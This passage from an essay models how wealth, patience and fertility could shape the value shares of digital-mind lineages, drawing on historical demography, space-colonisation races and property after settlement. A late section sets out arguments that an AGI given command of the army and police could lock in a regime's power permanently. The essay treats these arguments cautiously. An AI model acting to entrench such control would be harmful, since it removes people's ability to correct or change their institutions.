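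When customers choose the values of the minds they buy, wealth still matters because customers need money, but influence shifts from people who save to people who spend. If patient owners hold $90 of every $100 of wealth and use 1 percent of it each year to buy minds, they spend 90 cents. Everyone else, with $10 of wealth and some wages, might spend $2. The patient owners would then own 90 percent of the wealth but choose the values of only 31 percent of the new minds.

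Customers may also prefer minds with few commitments of their own, like the compliant minds that Bostrom and Shulman worry about. A mind built to serve whoever holds its licence can work for a rainforest foundation one day and a logging company the next while remaining faithful to its design. A sale, a bankruptcy or a theft could then change the value share suddenly, without any drift in the minds. Customers who can retrain the minds they buy could also change it, though the experiments on retraining suggest that the first maker's influence may be hard to remove completely.

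Besides protecting the welfare of new minds, a government could require all of them to hold certain values, such as respect for the law. That would make lineages more alike and leave less variation for selection to act on. It would also give whoever wrote the requirement a value share that no sponsor had paid for. Buyl and colleagues doubt that regulators could avoid this by demanding neutrality, because people disagree about what counts as neutral and a government could call its own views neutral. They would rather have developers disclose the choices that shape a model's outlook, and have regulators prevent a few companies from dominating the market.

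## Have the rich turned wealth into descendants?

A sponsor who can fix the values of new minds may still not want to create any. Some of the best evidence on whether people tend to use wealth to have more descendants comes from historians and demographers, who have counted the children of rich and poor people across several centuries.

### English wills

The rich had more children than the poor in pre-industrial England. Clark and Hamilton (2006), in *Survival of the Richest*, studied wills from 1585 to 1638 and found that the richest will-makers left twice as many children as the poorest. *Malthus and Darwin*, a draft chapter of Gregory Clark's book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), uses 2,731 men's wills from 1580 to 1640, most of them from the countryside. Men who left less than £25 typically had fewer than two surviving children, while those who left £1,000 or more had over four. A man needed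 about 2.07 children at his death for two of them to reach sixteen, so the poorest men weren't replacing themselves.

Poor men might have left children out of their wills if they had nothing to give them, so Clark checks for omissions. Daughters were the most likely to be left out, yet testators named 1.04 sons for every daughter, almost exactly the 1.03 he would expect if they had left nobody out. He also compares how often rich and poor men named any son, since even a poor man would rarely omit every son. The gap between rich and poor is just as strong on this measure.

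Wealth predicted surviving children much better than social status or literacy did. England's kings, queens, dukes and duchesses barely replaced themselves between 1480 and 1679, and from 1680 to 1729 each generation was a fifth smaller than the last. Clark blames violent deaths, but they can't be the whole explanation, because they made up only 7 percent of aristocratic deaths in the period when the aristocracy shrank.

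Parish registers show a similar pattern with a smaller gap. Boberg-Fazlic, Sharp and Weisdorf studied records from 26 parishes in a paper also called *Survival of the Richest*. They estimate that before 1750 a labourer or servant who became a father could expect 2.57 surviving children, and a merchant or professional 3.17, mainly because women in richer groups married younger. The gap may be smaller than in the wills because the registers list occupations instead of wealth.

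De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2019), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, object that such comparisons can miss people who never married or had no children. A class's reproduction rate is the fraction who marry, times the fraction of couples who have children, times the number of surviving children per couple that has any. If 70 percent of the upper class marry, 80 percent of those couples have children, and each couple with children raises four, the rate is 0.7 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.24 per person. A middle class with figures of 90 percent, 90 percent and 3.2 would have a higher rate, 2.59, despite its smaller families. De la Croix and colleagues find a similar pattern in the parish registers, where farmers and traders reproduced most and the elite reproduced no more than the lower classes.

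This is a serious objection to studies that count only parents, but Clark's averages include childless men who left wills. De la Croix and colleagues mainly count women's children and rank families by occupation, while Clark counts men's children and ranks the men by what they owned. Ownership is the more relevant measure for the argument about digital minds.

### Did the habits of the rich spread?

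Clark thinks all these children changed England. The static economy had too few places at the top for them, so merchants' sons became petty traders and craftsmen's sons became labourers. He believes they took their parents' patience and diligence with them. In *Urbanization, Health and Income in Malthusian Europe*, Clark writes that this favoured "the culture, and perhaps even the genes" of people oriented towards economic success for centuries before the Industrial Revolution. His claim is a human version of the selection argument, in which the rich use their wealth to raise children who share their values.

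The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey (2008), in *'You know, Ernest, the rich are different from you and me'*, complains that Gregory Clark never calculates how far the values could have spread, though she says his assumptions make this easy. Suppose 5 percent of people have the habits of the rich and leave twice as many children as everyone else. If all their children keep the habits, 63 percent of the population has them after five generations. But if half the children lose them and nobody else picks them up, the habits don't spread.

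The economist Samuel Bowles thinks the losses were much larger than that. In *Commentary on Clark, Gregory, A Farewell to Alms* (2007), he cites a survey in which the average correlation between parents' and children's personality measures was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. He concludes that a family's distinctive traits would almost disappear within a century.

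Selection can still occur when the correlation is weak, but it is slower. Suppose that people with more children are slightly more patient, so that the average child has a parent a tenth of a standard deviation above the population average. If children keep 13 percent of that difference and otherwise resemble the people around them, average patience rises by 0.013 standard deviations per generation, or 0.23 over the 18 or so generations between 1250 and 1800. The average person in 1800 would then be more patient than about 59 percent of people in 1250. Even this assumes a fairly strong link between patience and family size. In the mostly American studies Bowles reviews, personality explains at most about 4 percent of the variation in earnings.

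Values can also spread without descendants. McCloskey points out that if sober business habits made people rich, other families could have copied them from schools or from the hundreds of handbooks for young merchants. Boberg-Fazlic and colleagues found that the children of the rich did move into other classes, but they were few compared with the poorer population, and children of the poor were also entering the middle classes.

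Bowles notes that the rich had more surviving children in most pre-industrial societies for which we have data, including parts of Germany, France and Sweden, so this pattern doesn't explain why England industrialised first. His evidence weakens Clark's account of the Industrial Revolution, but it supports the narrower claim that wealth used to lead to more descendants.

### How the link broke

The link between wealth and more surviving children disappeared with industrialisation. For *Malthus to Modernity*, Clark and Cummins collected 14,865 wills of men who died between 1500 and 1914. Among men who married before about 1780, the rich had more than four surviving children on average. Rich men who married later had three or fewer, about the same as everyone else, though they could still have afforded large families. National birth figures don't show this change because the poor began to have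 more surviving children at the same time. Clark says the rich have had fewer children than the poor for most of the period since 1870.

*The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (Kolk, 2023) uses population registers to add up the incomes of Swedish men and women between the ages of 20 and 60. Men with higher lifetime disposable incomes had more children in every birth cohort studied, from 1940 to 1970. Among women, the relationship was negative in the earliest cohorts and gradually became positive in later ones.

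Part of the link between income and number of children exists because having children can raise measured income. Stockholm University's *Swedes with high incomes have more children* (2022) explains that disposable income includes child support, parental insurance and other transfers, some of which people receive because they are parents. Kolk finds a weaker link when he uses earnings, though it is still positive for men. Having children can reduce women's earnings, yet richer Swedish women now have more children than poorer ones. *Gendered Relationship of Childbearing with Earnings Accumulated by Midlife* reports that by age 44, women born in 1974 and 1975 had earned 32 percent less than men in Finland and 29 percent less in Sweden, and that childbearing strongly affects the gap.

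Sweden may not be unusual. In *Male income and reproductive success*, Collins describes how Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet followed British men born in one week of March 1958 until they were 46. They also looked at other societies, from subsistence groups to industrial ones, and found a strong link between men's income and their number of children. In N-IUSSP's *Income and fertility*, Kolk speculates that a positive relationship will appear in more and more countries this century.

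These studies measure income, but position two is about wealth. Two doctors with the same lifetime income could retire with very different fortunes if one saved half of it and the other spent it all on five children. A study of income would treat them as equally rich, so it can't show whether the patient owners who accumulate capital have larger families than other people.

### Growing without being rich

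Some groups have many children because their members believe they should. According to Bostrom's sources, the Hutterites oppose all birth control and see a large family as a sign of divine blessing. The Amish, another Anabaptist group, have five or more children per family on average. The Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies' *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts their numbers in North America at 421,200, up from 318,390 in 2017. That is about 3.2 percent growth a year, which doubles the population in 22 years. The Young Center gives a rounded figure of 20 years. *How Do I Count Thee* finds similar doubling times for most other measures of Amish growth, such as the number of households and church districts.

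Almost all of this growth comes from members' children rather than converts. Couples have many children, and at least 85 percent of those children join the church as adults. Five children per couple is 2.5 per adult, so if 85 percent stay, each adult leaves about 2.1 new members. If only 40 percent stayed, each adult would leave one new member and the church would stop growing. High fertility and high retention together can therefore spread Amish values quickly.

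If the doubling time stayed at 20 years, there would be about 430 million Amish in two centuries, more than the present population of the United States. This is an extrapolation, and land prices could slow the growth, since families already start new settlements partly to get fertile land at reasonable prices. But the growth began without great fortunes, and the richest families in the country are not multiplying nearly as fast.

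### Will inherited fertility raise future populations?

Groups like these suggest that low birth rates may be temporary. Bostrom thinks that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve preferences that lead to more children, such as an explicit wish for descendants, which Hanson also predicts, or an instinctive dislike of birth control. He cites studies that found some genetic influence on how many children people have. Cultural evolution might raise birth rates sooner, by spreading beliefs that favour large families.

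Whether that would reverse a population decline depends heavily on how many children keep the preference. In a hypothetical population of 100, two people belong to a high-fertility group that would double every generation if all its children stayed in it, while everyone else shrinks by a quarter. If all the children do stay, the total falls to 57 after three generations, then recovers to 145 after six. If half of them leave and behave like everyone else, the group never grows, and the total falls towards 10.

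Some of the English evidence suggests that the rich passed on part of their advantage in number of children. *Malthus and Darwin* found that the children of the richest testators had about 50 percent more children of their own than the children of the poorest did. If they had inherited all of their parents' advantage, the figure would have been close to 100 percent. Even the 50 percent may be due more to inherited money than to an inherited wish for children.

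Circumstances have repeatedly changed faster than selection could act, which counts against relying on inheritance. The English rich seem to have had more surviving children than other people since at least 1250, then stopped having large families within a generation or so around 1780. Among Swedish women, the link between income and number of children reversed between the 1940 and 1970 birth cohorts. Both changes were too fast for genes to have caused them. Bostrom's prediction applies only if society stops changing, so these reversals don't refute it, but they are a good reason to doubt that the condition will hold. High-fertility religions are a stronger candidate because they can limit change within their communities, but a retention rate of 85 percent today may not last until 2200.

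### How long family fortunes last

Wealth can keep paying for descendants only if heirs hold on to it. *Malthus and Darwin* uses wills to compare what 72 fathers and their sons owned at death, and rich fathers tended to have rich sons. Twenty of the fathers left less than £100 each, averaging £51, and their sons left an average of £123. The comparison covers only families in which both men left a will. Sons who lost everything would rarely have made one, so fortunes probably lasted less well than the wills suggest. Bowles says that wealth passed between generations at least as reliably among the Kipsigis, cattle herders in Kenya, and among landowners in eighteenth-century Sweden and nineteenth-century Germany.

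Clark and Hamilton nevertheless found that people in pre-industrial England mostly moved down the social scale. Large families divided their property, so sons could be rich and still be poorer than their fathers. A rich man's son typically ended up with about half of what his father had left, including the dowry his wife brought. If each man has two sons and nobody adds to the family's wealth, £1,000 becomes £500 per son, £250 per grandson and £125 per great-grandson. The eight great-grandsons together still have £1,000, though each is much poorer than the man who made the money.

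A lineage can thus keep its share of wealth while each member grows poorer. In Becker's model, the patient household that ends up with all the capital could divide its estate without reducing the lineage's wealth, as long as every heir stayed patient. One spendthrift among the eight great-grandsons could waste an eighth of it. Clark's comparison of fathers and sons covers only one generation, and a reliable tendency for rich men to have rich sons could still fade over ten generations.

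### From human parents to digital sponsors

Human biology limits how many descendants money can buy. In the wills, the richest men left at least forty times as much as the poorest but had only two or three times as many children. Someone who pays to create digital minds has no such limit, so a sponsor with forty times the money could create forty times as many. Among humans, a difference in how much people want children can easily outweigh a difference in wealth, but a difference in how much sponsors want to create digital minds would have to be enormous to do the same.

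Removing the limit on how many descendants people can have doesn't give them a reason to want more, though. As Bostrom observes, a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and very few men do. Couples in rich countries also have far fewer children than they could support. The English testators cared a great deal about who inherited from them, since they left almost everything to relatives and typically less than half a percent to the poor. But the rich of the nineteenth century evidently wanted their heirs to be rich without wanting more heirs.

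A digital sponsor with no interest in descendants may create a million minds because they are profitable, so the human record is a poor guide to how many that sponsor would create. It is a better guide when sponsors want minds that share their values and must accept lower returns to get them, because they would then be giving something up, as parents do.

Small groups that badly want to multiply could also matter sooner if they were digital. The Amish need about two centuries for ten doublings, while a digital population doubling every month, at Hanson's rate, would need ten months, provided it could pay for the hardware.

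## How long can the compounding run?

A digital population that started with humanity's current energy use and doubled every month would need the Sun's entire output in under four years. Humanity uses roughly 6 × 10^20 joules a year, and Shulman (2018), in *Financial returns of interstellar colonization for the sedentary*, gives the Sun's yearly output as 1.2 × 10^34 joules. The ratio is about 2 × 10^13, or 44 doublings. Beyond that point, a lineage could grow only by settling other stars or by taking what others already owned.

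Digital populations could therefore go through three phases: growth into unused resources near home, a race for distant resources, and a period when everything has an owner. The share formula works well only in the first phase.

### Growth near home

The first phase might be short. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says the economy has doubled about every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution, and that earlier accelerations suggest it might one day double every two weeks. Forty-four doublings would take about 660 years at fifteen years each, and about twenty months at two weeks each.

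The table shows how far lineage A, which starts with 1 percent of all wealth, could get by the time the other lineages have grown as much as each energy supply allows. The first column uses only the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface, about 9,000 times present energy use.

| Growth ratio | Sunlight on Earth | The Sun's whole output | The Sun's whole output, with hardware a million times more efficient |
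|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 1.1 | 2.5% | 18% | 46% |
| 1.2 | 5.9% | 82% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 49% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

(When A takes a large part of a fixed supply, it leaves less for the others to grow into. Allowing for this lowers the 49 percent to 42.)

A needs a growth ratio of about 1.15 to reach half by the time people are using all of the Sun's output. A lineage that starts as one person in eight billion needs about 1.75. A strong advantage could therefore decide the outcome before anyone left the Solar System. Hanson's willing workers would have such an advantage once wages dropped below what most people would accept. A growth ratio of 1.01 would make little difference by the time people were using all of the Sun's output.

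Better hardware could extend this phase by producing more thought per joule. An improvement that reached everyone at once wouldn't change the shares, so the last column assumes that efficiency gains compound like other growth and that A gets more of them.

Energy is also only a proxy for wealth. A lineage could grow richer by designing better minds, and nobody knows how much of the Sun's output it is practical to capture. But the result isn't very sensitive to these uncertainties. If the true limit were ten times higher, a growth ratio of 1.1 would bring A to 21 percent instead of 18.

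A first phase as short as twenty months would leave patient owners almost no time to pull ahead.

### Why distance slows growth

If settlers travel outwards in every direction at a constant speed, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of time. After 100 years, their resources are growing by 3 percent a year, after 1,000 years by 0.3 percent, and after a million years by 0.0003 percent. This is polynomial growth, which follows a fixed power of time, whereas exponential growth doubles at a fixed interval. Bostrom points out that even expansion at the speed of light adds resources only polynomially, while an unrestricted population of copies can grow exponentially.

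The share formula assumes that wealth produces more wealth wherever it is, which isn't true in a race outwards to claim stars. Only lineages at the edge can claim new stars, and a rich lineage surrounded by other people's property has nowhere to expand. Sandberg puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at about 10^22. If each had the Sun's output and the formula did hold, a growth ratio of 1.1 would take A's share from 1 percent to 97 percent.

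In this phase, a small advantage in speed can matter more than a similar advantage in growth rate did near home. Suppose two lineages are spreading across a flat disc of stars, each holding half of its edge, and one travels 1 percent faster. Where they meet, the fast settlers can keep level with the slow ones and still have speed left to move sideways into their path. By Pythagoras's theorem, they gain √(1.01² − 1) = 0.14 light years sideways for every light year outwards. By the time the disc is a thousand times as wide, and so holds a million times as many stars, the slow lineage has 19 percent of the edge and about a fifth of the stars. If both lineages had instead compounded near home, with the fast one growing at a 1 percent higher rate, the slow one would still have 47 percent after the same millionfold growth.

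A group can sometimes arrive sooner by leaving later. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light years, a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for. In another of his examples, one group has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years flying straight there, but can arrive in 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. To win, it has to gather for at least seven years but no more than forty. The richer group could have avoided losing by gathering resources first too.

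A lineage's wealth at the end of the first phase could still matter a lot afterward. The philosopher William MacAskill estimates in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Whoever controlled that energy could claim a great deal of territory very quickly.

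### What the frontier selects for

Hanson's two papers on space colonisation describe how a long race would affect the settlers. He uses "oasis" for a place with usable resources, such as a star, and "seed" for whatever a colony launches towards the next oasis.

The main result in Hanson's 1998 paper is that settlers at a stable leading edge do not increase in number. If they could increase while keeping their place, some could give up part of that increase to travel faster, and they would pull ahead to form a new edge. At a stable edge, on average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to settle another. A colony that spends resources on comfort launches fewer or slower seeds, and its descendants fall behind.

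In his later paper, Hanson explains why such a race might not start immediately. While growth and invention at home are still rapid, richer and better-equipped expeditions can overtake any colonists who break the rules. Once growth at home slows, settlers who are far enough away can ignore threats and rewards from home. In the cases solved in the 1998 paper, launching seeds also wasn't worthwhile until growth at home had slowed. Both results suggest that the race would begin about when the first phase ended.

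Selection at the frontier also requires settlers with different values, descendants who keep those values, and many generations of colonies. The number of generations depends on how far a seed can travel in one voyage. Hanson assumes that no seed can cross a million light years quickly and reliably without stopping, so settlers have to keep stopping to build. Sandberg considers probes that fly directly to distant galaxies, which would allow few generations of selection. Success would then depend mostly on wealth and preparation at the start. Hanson gives his assumptions at least a 5 percent chance of fitting at least 5 percent of our descendants.

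### Would colonies pay their owners?

Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of a star until someone reaches it. Shulman asks what happens if investors can stay at home and collect the returns. A robotic probe could surround another star with solar panels, use the energy for research, and send back discoveries, designs and entertainment.

By Shulman's figures, one year's energy from such a star would be about 10^16 times what the journey cost, but investors would have to wait for it. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a return that arrives in 1,000 years is worth 6 × 10^−14 of its face value, so the first year's energy is worth about 600 times the cost. At 7 percent, that energy is worth less than a quadrillionth of the cost. Shulman concludes that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could pay for themselves at current interest rates, while those travelling at a hundredth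 or less would need patient investors or very fast construction.

These multiples are calculated as if energy at a distant star were as useful as energy at home. Investors would receive only what the colonists could send, and Shulman says physical cargo might contain anything from half to less than a thousandth of the energy spent on sending it. But the margin is 16 powers of ten, so a mission can lose a great deal of energy and still be profitable.

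Crewed missions look far worse. In *The arithmetic of interstellar travel*, John Q (2013) scales up the cost of the Apollo programme and gets about $100 trillion per light-second for a colony of 10,000 people. At that rate, a trip to two then newly discovered planets 1,200 light years away would cost about $4 × 10^24. This estimate is a good reason not to send people in scaled-up Apollo craft, but it is less relevant to small probes, which can coast through empty space with very little fuel and carry digital settlers as data.

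If colonies are profitable, patient investors might claim distant stars even if they don't value expansion itself. They would need secure property rights across enormous distances. Shulman notes that an annual wealth tax of 2 percent would force even a perfectly patient investor to discount at 2 percent. Colonists might also stop favouring their sponsors and become ordinary trading partners. A new colony would then benefit everyone at home, whoever had paid for it, so few investors would want to fund one. A sponsor who simply wants more minds with its values is in a better position, because it needs the colonists to keep those values but doesn't need them to send anything back.

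### When everything has an owner

Lineages can't keep claiming new resources forever, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies beyond the reach of any ship. Once every reachable star has an owner, they can gain resources only from one another.

Their shares might then stay fixed. Hanson expects that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. Sandberg adds that owners could threaten to destroy their resources rather than surrender them, so an invader seeking those resources would end up worse off. MacAskill argues that if star systems are this easy to defend, the first division of them could last indefinitely. A finders-keepers rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Later trades and gifts would change the division, but he thinks it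 would still depend heavily on the initial one.

In Hanson's model, the fastest colonists want to move on, so they could leave each oasis almost empty. If a few settlers stay behind, even at rare oases, they can develop those places, repopulate the neighbourhood and hold it against later arrivals. Competition at the edge works weakly against leaving anyone behind, so Hanson expects the strategies of those who stay to be somewhat arbitrary. For a long time afterwards, most of the settled universe could reflect these settlers' habits more than those of the colonists at the edge.

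Secure property wouldn't stop patient owners from buying stars from impatient ones. The patient household in the earlier example needed 110 years to go from a tenth of all capital to half, which is almost nothing in a world that lasts billions of years. A rule against selling stars would prevent these purchases.

Turnover among minds can also change A's share. Suppose 1 percent of all minds die or become obsolete each year, and A's minds win slightly more than their share of the vacancies, enough for a growth ratio of 1.01. That ratio barely changed A's share in the first phase, but it now raises it from 1 percent to half in about 46,000 years. This requires open competition for the vacancies. If the hardware's owner chooses each replacement, the lineages' shares stay the same, and only the mix of minds within each lineage can change.

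### Upheavals at digital speed

Owners might not keep their property long enough for compounding to matter. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep happening at their historical intervals, but on digital timescales, a normal human lifetime would include an implausible number of them to survive. If upheavals have historically come once a century, and the minds that drive politics think a hundred times faster than humans, one would come every year. An owner with a 90 percent chance of keeping her property through each upheaval would have about one chance in 4,600 of still having it after eighty years.

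Digital wealth is also unusually easy to steal. A group of copies may earn its income from skills that exist as data, and a state's wealth might consist largely of such data. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a single act of piracy could then destroy much of the data's value. Selection would then favour lineages that are good at security, theft or choosing allies, whether or not they are patient or eager to multiply.

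Upheavals might not speed up as much as thought. Fast minds might plan a coup in an afternoon, but weapons and factories would still take time to build, and fast minds could also negotiate faster. Bostrom and Shulman think human security will require extremely stable peace and economic protections, which implies that such stability might be possible.

Even a small chance of stability gives owners a reason to save. Someone who faces a 5 percent risk each year of losing everything has about 5 chances in 10^23 of still being an owner in 1,000 years. If she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a permanent peace is about to begin, her chance rises to about 1 percent. For this reason, Shulman, drawing on the economist Martin Weitzman, argues that the fear of expropriation has only a limited effect on very long-term discount rates.

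### The case for permanent lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make such stability last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. They call a feature of the world locked in once the range of ways it might turn out in the long run has become much smaller. A locked-in society can therefore keep changing within limits.

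In MacAskill's summary of how this could work, a dominant government writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. It gives the AGI authority over the army and police, or makes sure that all their robots obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all. When later versions have learned and changed, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two rival countries could use a similar system to enforce a treaty, if each could verify what the other's military AI was built to do.

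MacAskill answers the usual objection, that nothing in history has lasted like this, by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. Human rulers die, their successors want different things, and new inventions upset their plans. Digital rulers needn't die, they could design successors who agree with them, and a civilisation that had invented almost everything would face few technological surprises.

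A regime could extend its hold on power in stages rather than securing it permanently at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold power for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 percent in each period, the leaders have a 4 percent chance of lasting thirty periods, or about ten billion years. If it starts at 10 percent and halves each period, their chance of lasting forever is about 81 percent.

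There is reason for caution because, as MacAskill acknowledges, castles and trenches protected their owners only until someone found a way around them. His argument holds only if defence keeps its advantage until nothing important is left to invent, and nobody can yet know whether it will. A 2018 summary on Shulman's blog, *Reflective Disequilibrium*, said that attempts to shape the character of a future society face "decaying influence". That is consistent with his later work on lock-in if AGI removes the causes of the decay, but the case for permanence then depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

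The enforcing AGI must also start with the right goals. Its stored original has the same weakness as the fixed overseer in Bostrom's safety pact, since after enough changes it might not understand the systems it has to judge.

Owners' values could change even if the stars were divided among them permanently. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people who agree today may not have thought for long enough to disagree. Two people who set out from the same place are still close together after ten metres, but could be far apart after a hundred miles. With powerful AI advisers and the ability to alter their own minds, people with similar values might reach very different conclusions.

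MacAskill thinks events this century will remove only about a third of the expected variance in how good the future turns out to be.

### What remains when selection stops

The effects of selection remain after it ends. If A has gone from 1 to 18 percent by the time growth stops, it keeps that share even if it no longer has any advantage. Something such as a tax, a war or a long period of slower growth than others would have to cut A's odds by a factor of about 21 to bring it back to 1 percent.

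The effect of a lock-in therefore depends on when it happens. A constitution that fixed every lineage's share of wealth before the first phase would hold A at 1 percent, while the same constitution adopted afterwards would protect A's gains. People who dislike the direction of selection have reason to want early limits on it, and lineages that are gaining have reason to delay them.

Values can fade after selection stops even if the lineages keep their wealth. If the values that settled at 79 percent in the earlier example lose their growth advantage but still leak at 1 percent per generation, their share falls to 40 percent within 69 generations and keeps falling towards zero, unless other minds sometimes adopt them. Exact copying or an AGI that enforced the values themselves could stop the leakage, but a law that only protected property could not.
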